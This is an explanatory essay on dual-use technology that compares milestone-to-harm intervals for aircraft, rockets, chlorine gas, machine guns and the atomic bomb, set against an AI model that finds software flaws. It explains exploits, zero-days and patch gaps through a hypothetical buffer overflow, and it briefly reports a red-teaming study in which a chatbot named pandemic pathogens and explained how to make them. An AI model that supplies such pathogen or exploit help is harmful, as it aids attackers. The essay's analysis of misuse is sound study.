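# From scientific milestone to first harm: dual-use technologies from nuclear weapons to AI vulnerability discovery

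## Background: dual-use technology and software vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public, but gave access to a group of large technology firms and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start on repairs (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Nine days later, in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, Krishnan (2026) compared the model to the atomic bomb, arguing that its makers might be unable to control it. He said he did not mean that it could kill on that scale.

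Nuclear physics and the search for software flaws are both dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends. Many other technologies are also dual-use, and a good number of them have known dates for both the first working demonstration and the first use to injure, destroy or steal. Whether those dates are a guide to the software case depends partly on what "dual use" means and partly on what happens to a flaw between the day a programmer writes it and the day the last user installs the fix.

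### Two senses of "dual use"

In its narrow sense, "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses. The National Academies' *The Nature of the Problem*, part of an American study of export controls from the 1980s, applies the term to products or data "with both commercial and military applications". The panel behind the study had the Soviet Union in mind. NATO counted 13,470 main battle tanks that it could deploy rapidly in 1984, and put the Warsaw Pact's at 26,900. NATO relied on better equipment to make up for its smaller numbers, and more and more of that equipment drew on commercial electronics. A computer that a Western firm sold to a Soviet factory might therefore help the Soviet army.

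Export officials still use the term in this sense, and they judge the item itself, regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. The University of Manchester advises its researchers in *Who decides what is classed as dual use* that classification rests "purely on technical specifications".

In the broad sense, "dual-use" describes research or technology that can do both good and harm, whoever causes them. Biologists needed this sense most, because they worried more about terrorists than armies and because a laboratory accident can do damage with no enemy involved. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, quote the World Health Organization's definition, which covers research with a clear intended benefit that "could easily be misapplied to do harm".

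The obvious trouble with the broad sense is that it lets in nearly everything. Kanetake, writing on export control, gives the example of a golf club, which is sports equipment or a bludgeon depending on who holds it. For export control, Kanetake says, only the civilian-and-military kind of duality counts. That does not narrow things as much as one might hope. A report to the US Congress, OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), had already observed that dual-use technology "means virtually all high technology". (OTA was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions.)

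OTA used the term in the summary of its November 1979 report without defining it, so its readers probably knew it already. That is earlier than two recent papers date it. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, write that OTA coined the term in the 1990s. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, searched for the earliest use and found one from 1993. It is unclear who used the term first, but Reppy, in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*, traces the concept to the dichotomies of the Cold War.

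Either sense of "dual-use" needs a threshold to exclude items such as golf clubs. The philosopher John Forge supplies one in a definition that Riebe and colleagues reproduce. He counts an item as dual-use only if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a "sufficiently high" risk that someone can design or produce a weapon with it or a sufficiently great threat that someone will build it into an improvised one. What counts as sufficient remains a matter of judgement. Riebe and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out technology that does harm without being part of any weapon.

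A small commercial drone is clearly dual-use under every definition, whether the term refers to civilian and military uses or to benefit and harm. People buy drones to take photographs and survey land. Righetti and Boulanin describe how Ukrainian soldiers adapted commercial drones for the battlefield, and how Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, an open-source program for flying multi-rotor aircraft, in drones that destroy themselves on the target. The Islamic State has used shop-bought drones in terrorist attacks. The machine is much the same in all these uses.

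A program that searches other programs for flaws is harder to classify. Officially, it can be dual-use in the narrow sense, because the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use exports, has covered "intrusion software" since 2013. But security companies complained that the vague definition put their research at risk, because defenders and attackers use many of the same tools. The arrangement also had to make exceptions for several kinds of ordinary programming tools.

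The narrow sense also classifies uses of software oddly. Criminals who lock up a hospital's files are civilians attacking civilians, while a technician who repairs an army's mail server is putting the same knowledge to military use and hurting nobody. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens make a similar point about quantum technology, noting that a brain scanner used to look for blast injuries in soldiers is a military application but would be strange to count as misuse.

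The broad sense therefore fits better, although there is an objection to applying it to software at all. Riebe and colleagues cite Lin, who argues that information technology does not belong with physics, chemistry and biology because communication and information serve general purposes and do no direct harm. That argument holds for a word processor but is much less convincing for a tool that produces a way into someone else's computer. The broad sense is also more practical for a history of first harms because it covers theft and extortion as well as acts of war, and theft and extortion make up much of the damage people do with software.

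### The life of a flaw

Consider a hypothetical program called Ferry, which a few thousand companies use to receive files from their customers. In 2011, a programmer writing the code that reads the name of an incoming file sets aside memory for 255 characters but forgets to check that the name fits. A longer name would overwrite the neighbouring memory, where Ferry records which instruction to run next. Ferry now has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. The flaw causes no problems because nobody sends a file with a name that long.

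Software flaws can go unnoticed for many years. One that Anthropic announced in April was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem.

On 9 March 2026 a woman who tests software for a living sends Ferry a file name of 400 characters, and Ferry crashes. Security researchers call an input like hers a *proof of concept*. It confirms that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but she can't steal anything with the crash alone. She needs another week to work out which of the 400 characters land on Ferry's note and how to make them point to her own commands. She then has an *exploit*, a program or procedure that uses the vulnerability, and can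 run whatever she likes on someone else's computer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, attackers have always lost time at this step, when they know of a bug but do not yet have an exploit that works.

Ferry's makers still don't know about the flaw. Until they do, it is a *zero-day*, so called because they have had zero days to fix it. The tester could choose not to tell them. A thief in her place would use the exploit quietly, and an intelligence agency might store it for later, though a stored exploit can leak. Krishnan recalls that in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and that other people used them to build WannaCry and NotPetya, attacks that shut down hospitals and crippled shipping companies.

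She reports it instead. By convention in the software industry, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days after the discovery or, if the flaw is fixed sooner, for about 45 days after the fix. Anthropic follows this rule for its own finds and describes it in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Ferry's programmers reproduce the crash, agree that it is serious and write a *patch*, a corrected version of the faulty code. It is one line long and rejects any file name over 255 characters. The flaw also gets a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, called a *CVE* ("common vulnerability and exposure"), so that everyone can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. A real example is CVE-2026-5194, a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy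 of a bank's website.

Ferry's makers release the patch on 1 June. The tester will keep her notes private until the middle of July to give customers time to install it. Her silence gives limited protection, because anyone can now compare the old and new versions of Ferry and find the added length check on file names. From that check, an attacker who has never heard of the tester can tell where the flaw is. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". The flaw has become an *n-day*, where n is the number of days since it became public. It is harmless on machines with the new version but as dangerous as before on the rest, and more people now know about it.

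With open-source software, attackers can learn about a vulnerability from its public fix before users receive that fix. Mozilla puts fixes for its Firefox browser in a public code repository first and sends them to users in a later release. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues examined, the median delay was 19 days, which they consider fast by industry standards.

Once a patch is released, people still have to install it. Security specialists call the period when a patch exists but some machines lack it the *patch gap*. Microsoft issues most Windows patches once a month. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating large groups of computers, takes seven days to send a patch to 90 per cent of the machines and forces a restart on day 11. They consider this the fast end of the range. Industrial controllers and medical devices are at the slow end,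 because their owners can often update them only during fixed maintenance periods. Krishnan notes that an operator cannot stop a nuclear reactor every time a vendor releases an update.

The usual measure of this race is the *time-to-exploit*, the time between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. If thieves first break into a company through Ferry on 24 June, the time-to-exploit is 23 days. If another gang is later found to have discovered the flaw independently and used it on 20 May, the figure becomes minus 12 days, and the flaw was a zero-day when it was first used to cause harm. Xiao and colleagues give some real values. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft issued a patch, so the flaw it used, which an intelligence agency had once kept secret, was by then an n-day, and the victims were people who had not updated. For Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, a public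 exploit took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

Most flaws are not resolved as neatly as Ferry's. Anthropic's May update covers more than a thousand open-source projects that the company had searched with Mythos Preview. The model flagged 6,202 possible vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and 75 of those had a patch. That number is low partly because many of the 90-day periods had only just begun, and Anthropic may have missed patches because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers said that they were short of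 people, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The count also includes patches that users may not have installed.

### Why one discovery serves repair and attack

Ferry's programmers need the tester's 400-character file name to reproduce the problem, but a thief would start from it too. She could report only the crash and hold back the finished exploit, as careful finders sometimes do, but any description detailed enough for someone to repair the flaw is also detailed enough for someone to attack it.

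Attackers and defenders can also use the same tests. When Xiao and colleagues tested whether AI models could use Firefox's patches to attack it, they ran each crashing input against the old and new versions, and counted it only if the old version crashed and the new one did not. A maintainer checking whether a patch works would run the same test and hope for the same result. Anthropic says more generally that the abilities that make such a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it good at finding and fixing flaws.

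Ferry's makers then have to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade thousands of companies to install it. A thief needs only one company that hasn't installed it, but has to find that company, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues stress that this also takes time and resources. The delay between a flaw becoming discoverable and someone being harmed arises during this work.

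Other technologies also had delays between a technical milestone and the first harm, with other causes such as scarce materials, secrecy, skills that took years to learn, or the absence of anyone with a reason to do harm. Calling an AI model a nuclear bomb suggests, among other things, that these past delays are informative about the next one. What, if anything, can we learn from them about a machine that finds flaws in software?

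## What counts as the milestone and what counts as the first harm

A pilot first threw bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, nearly eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903 and six years after the first machine that could stay up for more than a few minutes. If a crash counts as harm, the first death came less than five years after the first flight. All of these figures are correct, and choosing between them can make past technologies look slow or fast, so any interval needs to be given with the events that start and end it.

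### Two ladders

The starting date can fall at any of four stages. The first is a *statement of the principle*, which gives others a reason to think the thing can be done. The second is a *laboratory demonstration*, in which it is done once, under favourable conditions. The third is a *working device*, which does the job well enough to be useful to its builder. The fourth is a *device others can use*, which people can buy or copy without having the builder's skill.

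Ferry, the imaginary file-transfer program, fits this ladder well enough. Programmers had known for decades that overlong input can overwrite a program's instructions. The crash the tester caused was a demonstration, and the exploit she had a week later was a working device. If she had wrapped the exploit in a program that took only the victim's address as input, almost anybody could have used it.

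Harm also has levels. An *accident* needs no ill will; for example, the tester might have crashed a hospital's copy of Ferry by mistake. In an *attempted attack*, someone tries to do damage but fails, perhaps because the target has already installed the patch. The next levels are the *first deliberate victim* and then *mass harm*, which has no agreed threshold. *First harm* is best kept for the first time someone deliberately uses a technology to injure, destroy or steal. This definition excludes accidents but leaves some doubt about whether attacks that hit nothing count, which matters for aircraft.

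Four definitions of the milestone and four of the first harm give sixteen possible intervals for a single technology. Some can be negative, since people may die testing a machine before it goes on sale.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates similar stages for the misuse of AI systems: plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose even once. Researchers usually find out by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Performance is how reliably and cheaply the system serves that purpose, and how much better it does so than the tools attackers already have. Observed use is whether anyone uses a system for that purpose in the real world.

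The best illustration is a preprint from June 2023, in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to name four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but nobody had checked whether the students would have done as well with Google, so the exercise addressed Plausibility but not Performance. Later studies that made the comparison had more mixed results.

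Plausibility corresponds roughly to the laboratory demonstration, and Observed use to the deliberate rungs of the harm ladder. Performance covers the two kinds of device, and it also considers whether anyone would want to use them, which the milestone ladder does not. Even a device that works perfectly can go unused because an older tool does the same job for less.

Goldstein and Sastry designed their stages for judging how likely a misuse is, and using them to date events can introduce two errors. A failed test does not prove that a system lacks an ability, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have brought it out. The recorded milestone may therefore be too late, which makes the interval look shorter than it was. People who misuse a system also tend to hide it, so the recorded first harm may be too late as well, which makes the interval look longer. These errors matter little for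 aeroplanes, because people notice when a camp is bombed. For software, both errors can be large, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Aircraft: December 1903 to November 1911

On 17 December 1903 Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds and covered 37 metres. The brothers made three more flights that day, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight*. This showed that a powered machine could fly, but the machine could not yet be used for travel. The Wrights needed two more seasons to build an aeroplane that could turn, circle and land without breaking. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 30 circuits of a field near Dayton, Ohio, and landed after 39 and a half minutes because he had run out of petrol. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *1905* calls this machine the first practical airplane.

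The first bombs fell on 1 November 1911 in what is now Libya, where Italy was fighting the Ottoman Empire. Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti took off with four grenades, threw three at a camp in the oasis of Ain Zara and saved the last for another oasis. *Episodes in the history of bombing*, from Geographical Imaginations, quotes the letter in which he described the attack to his father.

Gavotti dropped his grenades 7 years, 10 months and 15 days after the first flight, and 6 years and 27 days after the first practical aeroplane.

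Engineering accounts for the difference between the two figures, but the remaining six years had more to do with selling. The Wrights offered their machine to the US Secretary of War within days of the long flight, and he turned them down. Wilbur had already worried that more flying would give away a machine that was still "a complete secret" (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). In November 1905 the brothers took the aeroplane apart, hid the pieces, and did not fly again for nearly three years. They would show it only to buyers who had first agreed a price. The British refused to buy something they had not seen. The French did not believe that anyone could fly 24 miles without the American newspapers noticing, and they also thought $200,000 was too much.

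Progress was faster once governments were buying aeroplanes. The U.S. Army signed a contract with the Wrights in February 1908 and accepted their aeroplane in the summer of 1909. Geographical Imaginations reports that by 1910 France had 36 flying machines and Italy had one. Italy declared war on 29 September 1911 and sent nine aeroplanes to Libya. Gavotti took off 33 days after the declaration. So part of the interval was the wait for a war involving a country that owned aeroplanes.

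Law did little to fill the gap. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years (*Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, Chest of Books). The ban ended on 4 September 1905, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register. That was a month before Wilbur's long flight, and while the ban was in force no aeroplane could have carried a bomb a useful distance.

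The date of Gavotti's attack is known to the day, but it is less clear whether he hurt anybody. The *Manchester Guardian*, in a report reprinted by the history blog Airminded (2011), said that the explosions had "frightful effects" and that the Turks ran for the caves. Gavotti himself saw a small dark cloud in the middle of the camp. Zenko (2011) writes in *Airpower Turns 100* that most of the grenades went off in open desert and that others hit noncombatants. The first firmer figures come from the British War Office, which estimated that bombs killed 26 people on the Turkish side and wounded 70 between March and June 1912. The date of the first deliberate victim could therefore be off by some months.

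Mass harm took longer. A German aeroplane bombed Paris on 30 August 1914, more than ten and a half years after the first flight, and according to HistoryNet one woman reportedly died. Air raids and Zeppelins killed 250 people in the city during the war.

Italian aeroplanes had probably helped to kill people before Gavotti threw anything. Smithsonian magazine's *The World's First Warplane* (2011) dates the first reconnaissance flight of the war, by Captain Carlo Piazza, to 23 October, though Zenko puts it two days later. According to Zenko, pilots spotted Turkish troops advancing, and Italian ground forces then surprised and defeated them. On 28 October, aircraft helped to aim naval guns. A strict definition of harm by aeroplane would exclude these cases because the aeroplane was not the weapon, which is the same gap that Riebe and colleagues found in John Forge's definition of dual use. Including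 them moves the date of first harm in Libya by about a week. The choice would matter much more for the First World War, in which aircraft did so much of their damage by directing artillery.

### Rockets: 1923 or 1926 to September 1944

For rockets, both dates depend on which technology is meant. If it is rockets in general, the first harm came long before the modern pioneers were born, because soldiers had been firing gunpowder rockets at each other for centuries. The liquid-fuelled rocket, which could in principle go much further, was new in the 1920s.

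Hermann Oberth stated the principle in 1923, in a book on reaching the planets. According to Dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, the book covered multi-stage liquid-fuelled rockets, space stations, solar sails and even ion drives. The American physicist Robert Goddard demonstrated the principle on 16 March 1926, when he launched a liquid-fuelled rocket from a farm in Massachusetts. It flew for about two and a half seconds. The first deliberate killings came on 8 September 1944, when the German army began firing V-2 missiles at Paris and London. That was about 21 years after Oberth's book, and 18 years, 5 months and 23 days after Goddard's launch.

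The two milestones are close together, so the choice between them barely changes the interval. Starting instead from the V-2's first successful test flight, on 3 October 1942, shortens it a great deal, to 1 year, 11 months and 5 days.

The early rocket builders were amateurs. In 1927 a few enthusiasts for Oberth's ideas founded the Society for Space Travel in Breslau, then a German city. From 1930 they tested rockets at a disused ammunition dump outside Berlin, paid for by membership dues and a few donations. Their first model rose 18 metres and a later one more than a kilometre. Then the Depression reduced the society's membership and funds. In 1932 it arranged a demonstration for the army. The launch failed, but the army still offered a contract, which the society rejected after a furious internal argument.

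The refusal made little difference, because the army hired several of the best members, starting with Wernher von Braun. In 1933, after Hitler came to power, the army offered to take over the whole society and give it proper laboratories and ample funding, on condition that the work was secret and aimed at weapons. The society's leader refused again. The Gestapo closed the society in 1934, the state restricted civilian rocket research, and many of the members followed von Braun into army work.

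For about twelve of the 21 years, an army was paying engineers to build a weapon. A liquid-fuelled missile was very hard to make, and that difficulty seems to explain the delay in those later years. But the amateurs had neither the money nor the wish to build a V-2. Without the army, the interval might have been far longer, or there might have been no first harm to date.

### Chlorine: 1774 to April 1915

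The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele made chlorine in 1774 and noticed its choking smell. In the following century manufacturers produced it in bulk for bleaching. In 1888 the German firm BASF worked out how to liquefy it on an industrial scale, so customers could then have it delivered in steel cylinders. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of these cylinders and let the wind carry the gas to the opposing trenches.

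The interval is about 141 years if counted from Scheele and about 27 if counted from liquid chlorine in cylinders. Neither figure is a good measure of how long it takes to turn chlorine into a weapon. The attack came a few months after the chemist Fritz Haber proposed, in the winter of 1914–15, releasing the gas from cylinders. The milestone that mattered was a decision to use the gas, together with a way of getting it to the enemy.

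The idea of using gas as a weapon was not new either. The 1899 conference that banned bombs from balloons also banned projectiles whose "sole purpose" was to spread asphyxiating gases, according to the text in Chest of Books. The delegates foresaw the harm nearly sixteen years ahead, but they expected projectiles to deliver the gas. The Germans released it from open cylinders instead, so they could claim to be within the letter of the ban, although it is hard to believe that the delegates would have agreed.

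Trench warfare provided the two conditions that had been missing, an enemy who stayed in one place downwind and commanders frustrated enough to try it. The attack also went from no harm to mass harm in an afternoon, whereas aircraft had taken years to go from dropping a few grenades to the raids on Paris.

Chlorine shows that a long interval without harm can be falsely reassuring. People had known about the gas for over a century without using it as a weapon, but by 1914 that record was almost no help in predicting the next year. When factories already make a substance by the ton, the delay depends on whether somebody has a reason and a method to use it for harm, and both can arrive quickly.

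### Weapons from the start, and accidents

Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked machine gun on 4 November 1862. The National Archives' *The Gatling Gun Patent Drawing* dates its first use to the siege of Petersburg, Virginia, in 1864–65, about two years later. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* explains the delay. The US Army's Ordnance Department was slow to take up any new weapon, and Gatling turned out to belong to a secret society that sympathised with the enemy. A few commanders obtained guns themselves, some with private money.

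Those two years are not comparable with the aeroplane's eight. The Gatling gun was designed as a weapon, so it was never dual-use by Forge's definition. Nobody had to convert it from a peaceful use, and the interval measures only how quickly an army bought it. If the technology is the machine gun in general, the interval may be negative. Union troops on the Potomac had an earlier crank-operated gun, and American Heritage suggests that it may have killed a Confederate soldier by February 1862, months before Gatling had his patent.

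Purpose-built weapons are hard to set aside because the same technology can begin as a dual-use principle and later become a weapon. Oberth's principles served space travel and bombardment equally well, but the V-2 was designed as a weapon from the start. The same is true of nuclear fission and the bomb that grew out of it. An interval that starts from a principle includes the time it took for someone to want a weapon, and an interval that starts from a weapon's first test does not, so an average over both kinds would be meaningless.

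Accidents raise a different problem because they can kill people well before the first attack, as happened with both aeroplanes and rockets. On 17 September 1908, four years and nine months after the first flight, Orville Wright crashed at Fort Myer, Virginia, while demonstrating an aeroplane to the army. The crash killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Max Valier, one of the founders of the Society for Space Travel, died in a rocket accident in May 1930, a little over four years after Goddard's launch. One would expect such early deaths, since the people nearest to an unreliable machine are the ones building and testing it.

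An accident is evidence that a machine is dangerous to its users, but it is poor evidence about when somebody will use the machine against others. Selfridge's death may even have delayed such use. The War Department postponed delivery of the aircraft until the following summer because of the crash, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1908 -- First Fatality in a Powered Aircraft*.

### Inventors who misjudged the use

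In an 1877 letter quoted by HistoryNet, Gatling wrote that he had wanted a gun that would "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred". He reasoned that armies could then be smaller, so fewer men would die of the diseases that killed most soldiers. If he believed this, he was badly wrong. Two years later, according to American Heritage, a single British Gatling cut down 473 Zulus in a few minutes.

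There is some reason to doubt that he believed it at the time. He was writing fifteen years after the patent. In February 1864 he had told President Lincoln that the gun was "just the thing needed to aid in crushing the present rebellion", a line from another letter in HistoryNet. And in August 1877, the year of the humanitarian explanation, his company wrote to a railway that had just been through a violent strike. One gun, it promised, "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear". (Harry's Place reprints the offer in *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013).)

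Orville Wright's recollection needs the same caution. In a June 1917 letter that appears in Discerning History's *How Airplanes Would Make War Impossible* (2015), he wrote that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars "practically impossible", because governments would see that surprise attacks could no longer win. But on 18 January 1905 Wilbur and Orville Wright (1905) had written to their congressman to offer the machine for "scouting and carrying messages in time of war". The two letters can just be reconciled if scouts were to make surprise impossible, but the brothers cannot have believed that armies would ignore the aeroplane.

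They were also partly right. In Libya, aeroplanes were best at scouting, and the Italians increasingly dropped leaflets instead of bombs. As late as July 1917, Orville told the *New York Times* that he had never thought bombing was the aeroplane's most important function. But he was wrong about how better scouting would affect a war. As he acknowledged, it helped both sides aim their artillery.

Dynomight points out that Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian whom much of the world credits with inventing the aeroplane, proposed war as the main practical use of airships in his 1904 book about them, including attacks on ships and submarines. He has a reputation as a pacifist whom the generals betrayed, but he turned against military flying only later, after seeing some of it. He asked the League of Nations to ban aeroplanes as weapons, and in 1932, when they were used in a Brazilian civil conflict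 near his home, he asked a friend why he had invented such a thing.

Others had judged better, with less evidence. H. G. Wells wrote in 1901 that once an aeroplane had flown and landed safely "the new invention will be most assuredly applied to war", although he thought that such a flight might take until 1950. In February 1912, three months after Gavotti's flight, a group of British campaigners appealed for a check on military aircraft. Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010) quotes them rejecting outright the hope that the horror of air war would frighten nations into peace. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* uses the aeroplane as an example of an invention whose potential for harm people could see before it existed.

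It was therefore easier to foresee that someone would use these inventions in war than to foresee the particular use or the user. This is why Goldstein and Sastry want investigators of real misuse to record the application, the actor and how often the misuse happens. In their example from computing, American officials in the 1980s feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into US networks. That did not happen. Criminals used encryption to hide their activities, so anyone measuring the time until a Soviet break-in would have been watching for the wrong event.

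## Nuclear weapons: from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima and the Soviet test

Physicists foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone could build one. They expected the danger to come from Germany, but the United States dropped the first bomb, on the Japanese city of Hiroshima, on 6 August 1945. This was a little over six and a half years after two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, and three weeks after the first nuclear explosion. As with the aeroplane, the length of the interval depends on the choice of milestone. The records are unusually full, so it is possible to say how most of the time was spent.

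### From a London street to Hiroshima

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent atomic physicist of his day, said in a lecture that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the lecture in a newspaper and was still thinking about it when, at a traffic light, he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If a neutron (a particle from an atom's nucleus) could split an atom, and the atom gave off two neutrons as it split, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. A large enough mass of the right element would then release energy on an industrial scale, or explode. Toby Ord, who retells the story in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), cautions that Szilard may not have had the idea so clearly that day. Szilard certainly saw the military use early, as he had read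 a novel about atomic war by H. G. Wells in 1932.

Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. Uranium does, and Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Segrè, who took part in the experiments, writes in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that almost five years passed before anyone understood what the neutrons were doing.

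In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. They wrote to their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. After that, the chain reaction was easy to think of. According to Ord, only Szilard and one Soviet physicist had thought of it in the previous six years, but three others did within about a week of the news. Szilard tried to persuade them to keep quiet, with mixed success.

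It was still unclear whether a bomb was practical. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion, and contains less than one per cent of the lighter uranium-235 that can. The first published estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb was in tons. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, put the figure for pure uranium-235 at "something like a pound or two". This was too low but much closer to the real figure, and it meant an aeroplane might carry the weapon. Their secret memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

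The Americans were slower. Szilard had drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign in August 1939, and Roosevelt responded by appointing a committee. Its first grant for experiments was $6,000, according to the American Institute of Physics chronology *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. The government did not decide on a full-scale programme until 1942, after Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, and it put the programme under the army and General Leslie Groves. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a reactor on a racket court at the University of Chicago. On 16 July 1945 the project set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once and about 140,000 in total within five months. A second bomb, dropped on Nagasaki three days later, killed somewhat more than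 half as many.

| Starting point | Date | Time to Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea of a chain reaction | September 1933 | almost 12 years |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | over 6½ years |
| Frisch and Peierls's estimate | February 1940 | about 5½ years |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 2 years and 8 months |
| Trinity test | 16 July 1945 | 21 days |

The 21 days between Trinity and Hiroshima somewhat overstate the gap, because the two explosions involved different weapons. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and had a simpler design. Its makers were so confident in it that they saw no need for a full test, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history (Fehner and Gosling 2012). The first uranium bomb ever exploded was therefore the one that destroyed Hiroshima, so that weapon's first demonstration was also its first harm. The plutonium design tested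 at Trinity was used on Nagasaki 24 days later.

The milestone itself, the Trinity test, also caused accidental harm the same day. Army agents had tried to map everyone living within forty miles of the site, but they missed several ranch families, and radioactive dust fell on them. Fehner and Gosling report that the families showed little outward injury, but their livestock suffered burns and bleeding. The project's chief medical officer told Groves that any similar test would need a site with no inhabitants for at least 150 miles around.

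### What took the time

Ord grades the prerequisites for building the bomb by difficulty. A country needed the basic science, a government prepared to pay, a working design, and either uranium-235 or plutonium. He calls a prerequisite "easy" if almost every major power could meet it in less than a year, and "medium" if some major powers failed at it or lost years over it. A "hard" one needed about a year of concerted effort by the best people in the world. An "extreme" one needed many years of worldwide scientific enquiry or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

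Uranium-235 was expensive to separate because it is chemically identical to uranium-238 and weighs almost the same. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could separate enough of it for a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". When he later saw the size of the project, he joked that he had been right. Plutonium, which chemists at Berkeley first isolated in early 1941, was cheaper to obtain because it forms from ordinary uranium inside a reactor and chemists can then extract it. But it would not work in the simple type of bomb, so the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to develop the far more difficult implosion bomb. Ord thinks the implosion bomb would probably not have been ready in time without three particular experts.

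Most Manhattan Project workers were far from Los Alamos. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) draws on a formerly secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, when construction was at its height, and Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand at most. Many workers did not stay long, and at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, the construction force turned over at an average of 20 per cent a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, though he had to assume the same turnover rate at every site.

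Ord puts the project's cost through August 1945 at $1.83 billion, including the refitting of bombers. Fehner and Gosling say that the project had spent $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the monthly accounts, which a reader posted below Wellerstein's article, reach that total only in December 1946. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60 per cent of the budget and Hanford took 20 per cent. Los Alamos and all other research together took 8 per cent. That small share understates how difficult the science was. Ord points out that scientists were cheap to hire but very scarce, and that no amount of money would have produced many more within six years.

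The project also spent money to save time in other ways. When Groves's staff did not know which method of separating uranium would work, they built plants for several at once. They also developed the uranium and plutonium bombs side by side. The two bombs posed different problems, yet both were ready for use within three days of each other. Ord says this may partly be coincidence, but he also credits good planning and a budget that let managers put more resources into whichever bomb was falling behind.

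None of this explains the first half of the interval. According to Ord, the American government did nothing for about half a year after the news of fission, gave minor support for three years, and made a major commitment only for the last three. The minor support cost about $15 million, less than a hundredth of the spending that followed. For part of that time, Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, had the British MAUD report but did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and then told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Hesitant governments had delayed the Wright brothers for years in much the same way.

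The MAUD report's optimism may have helped win approval for the bomb project. The report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that. A government that had seen an accurate estimate in 1941 might well have spent the money on something else.

### A war, a feared rival and a willing state

The atomic bomb came out of a project that existed because of a war, and it was ready before that war ended. Unlike the aeroplane, it could therefore be used in war as soon as it was built.

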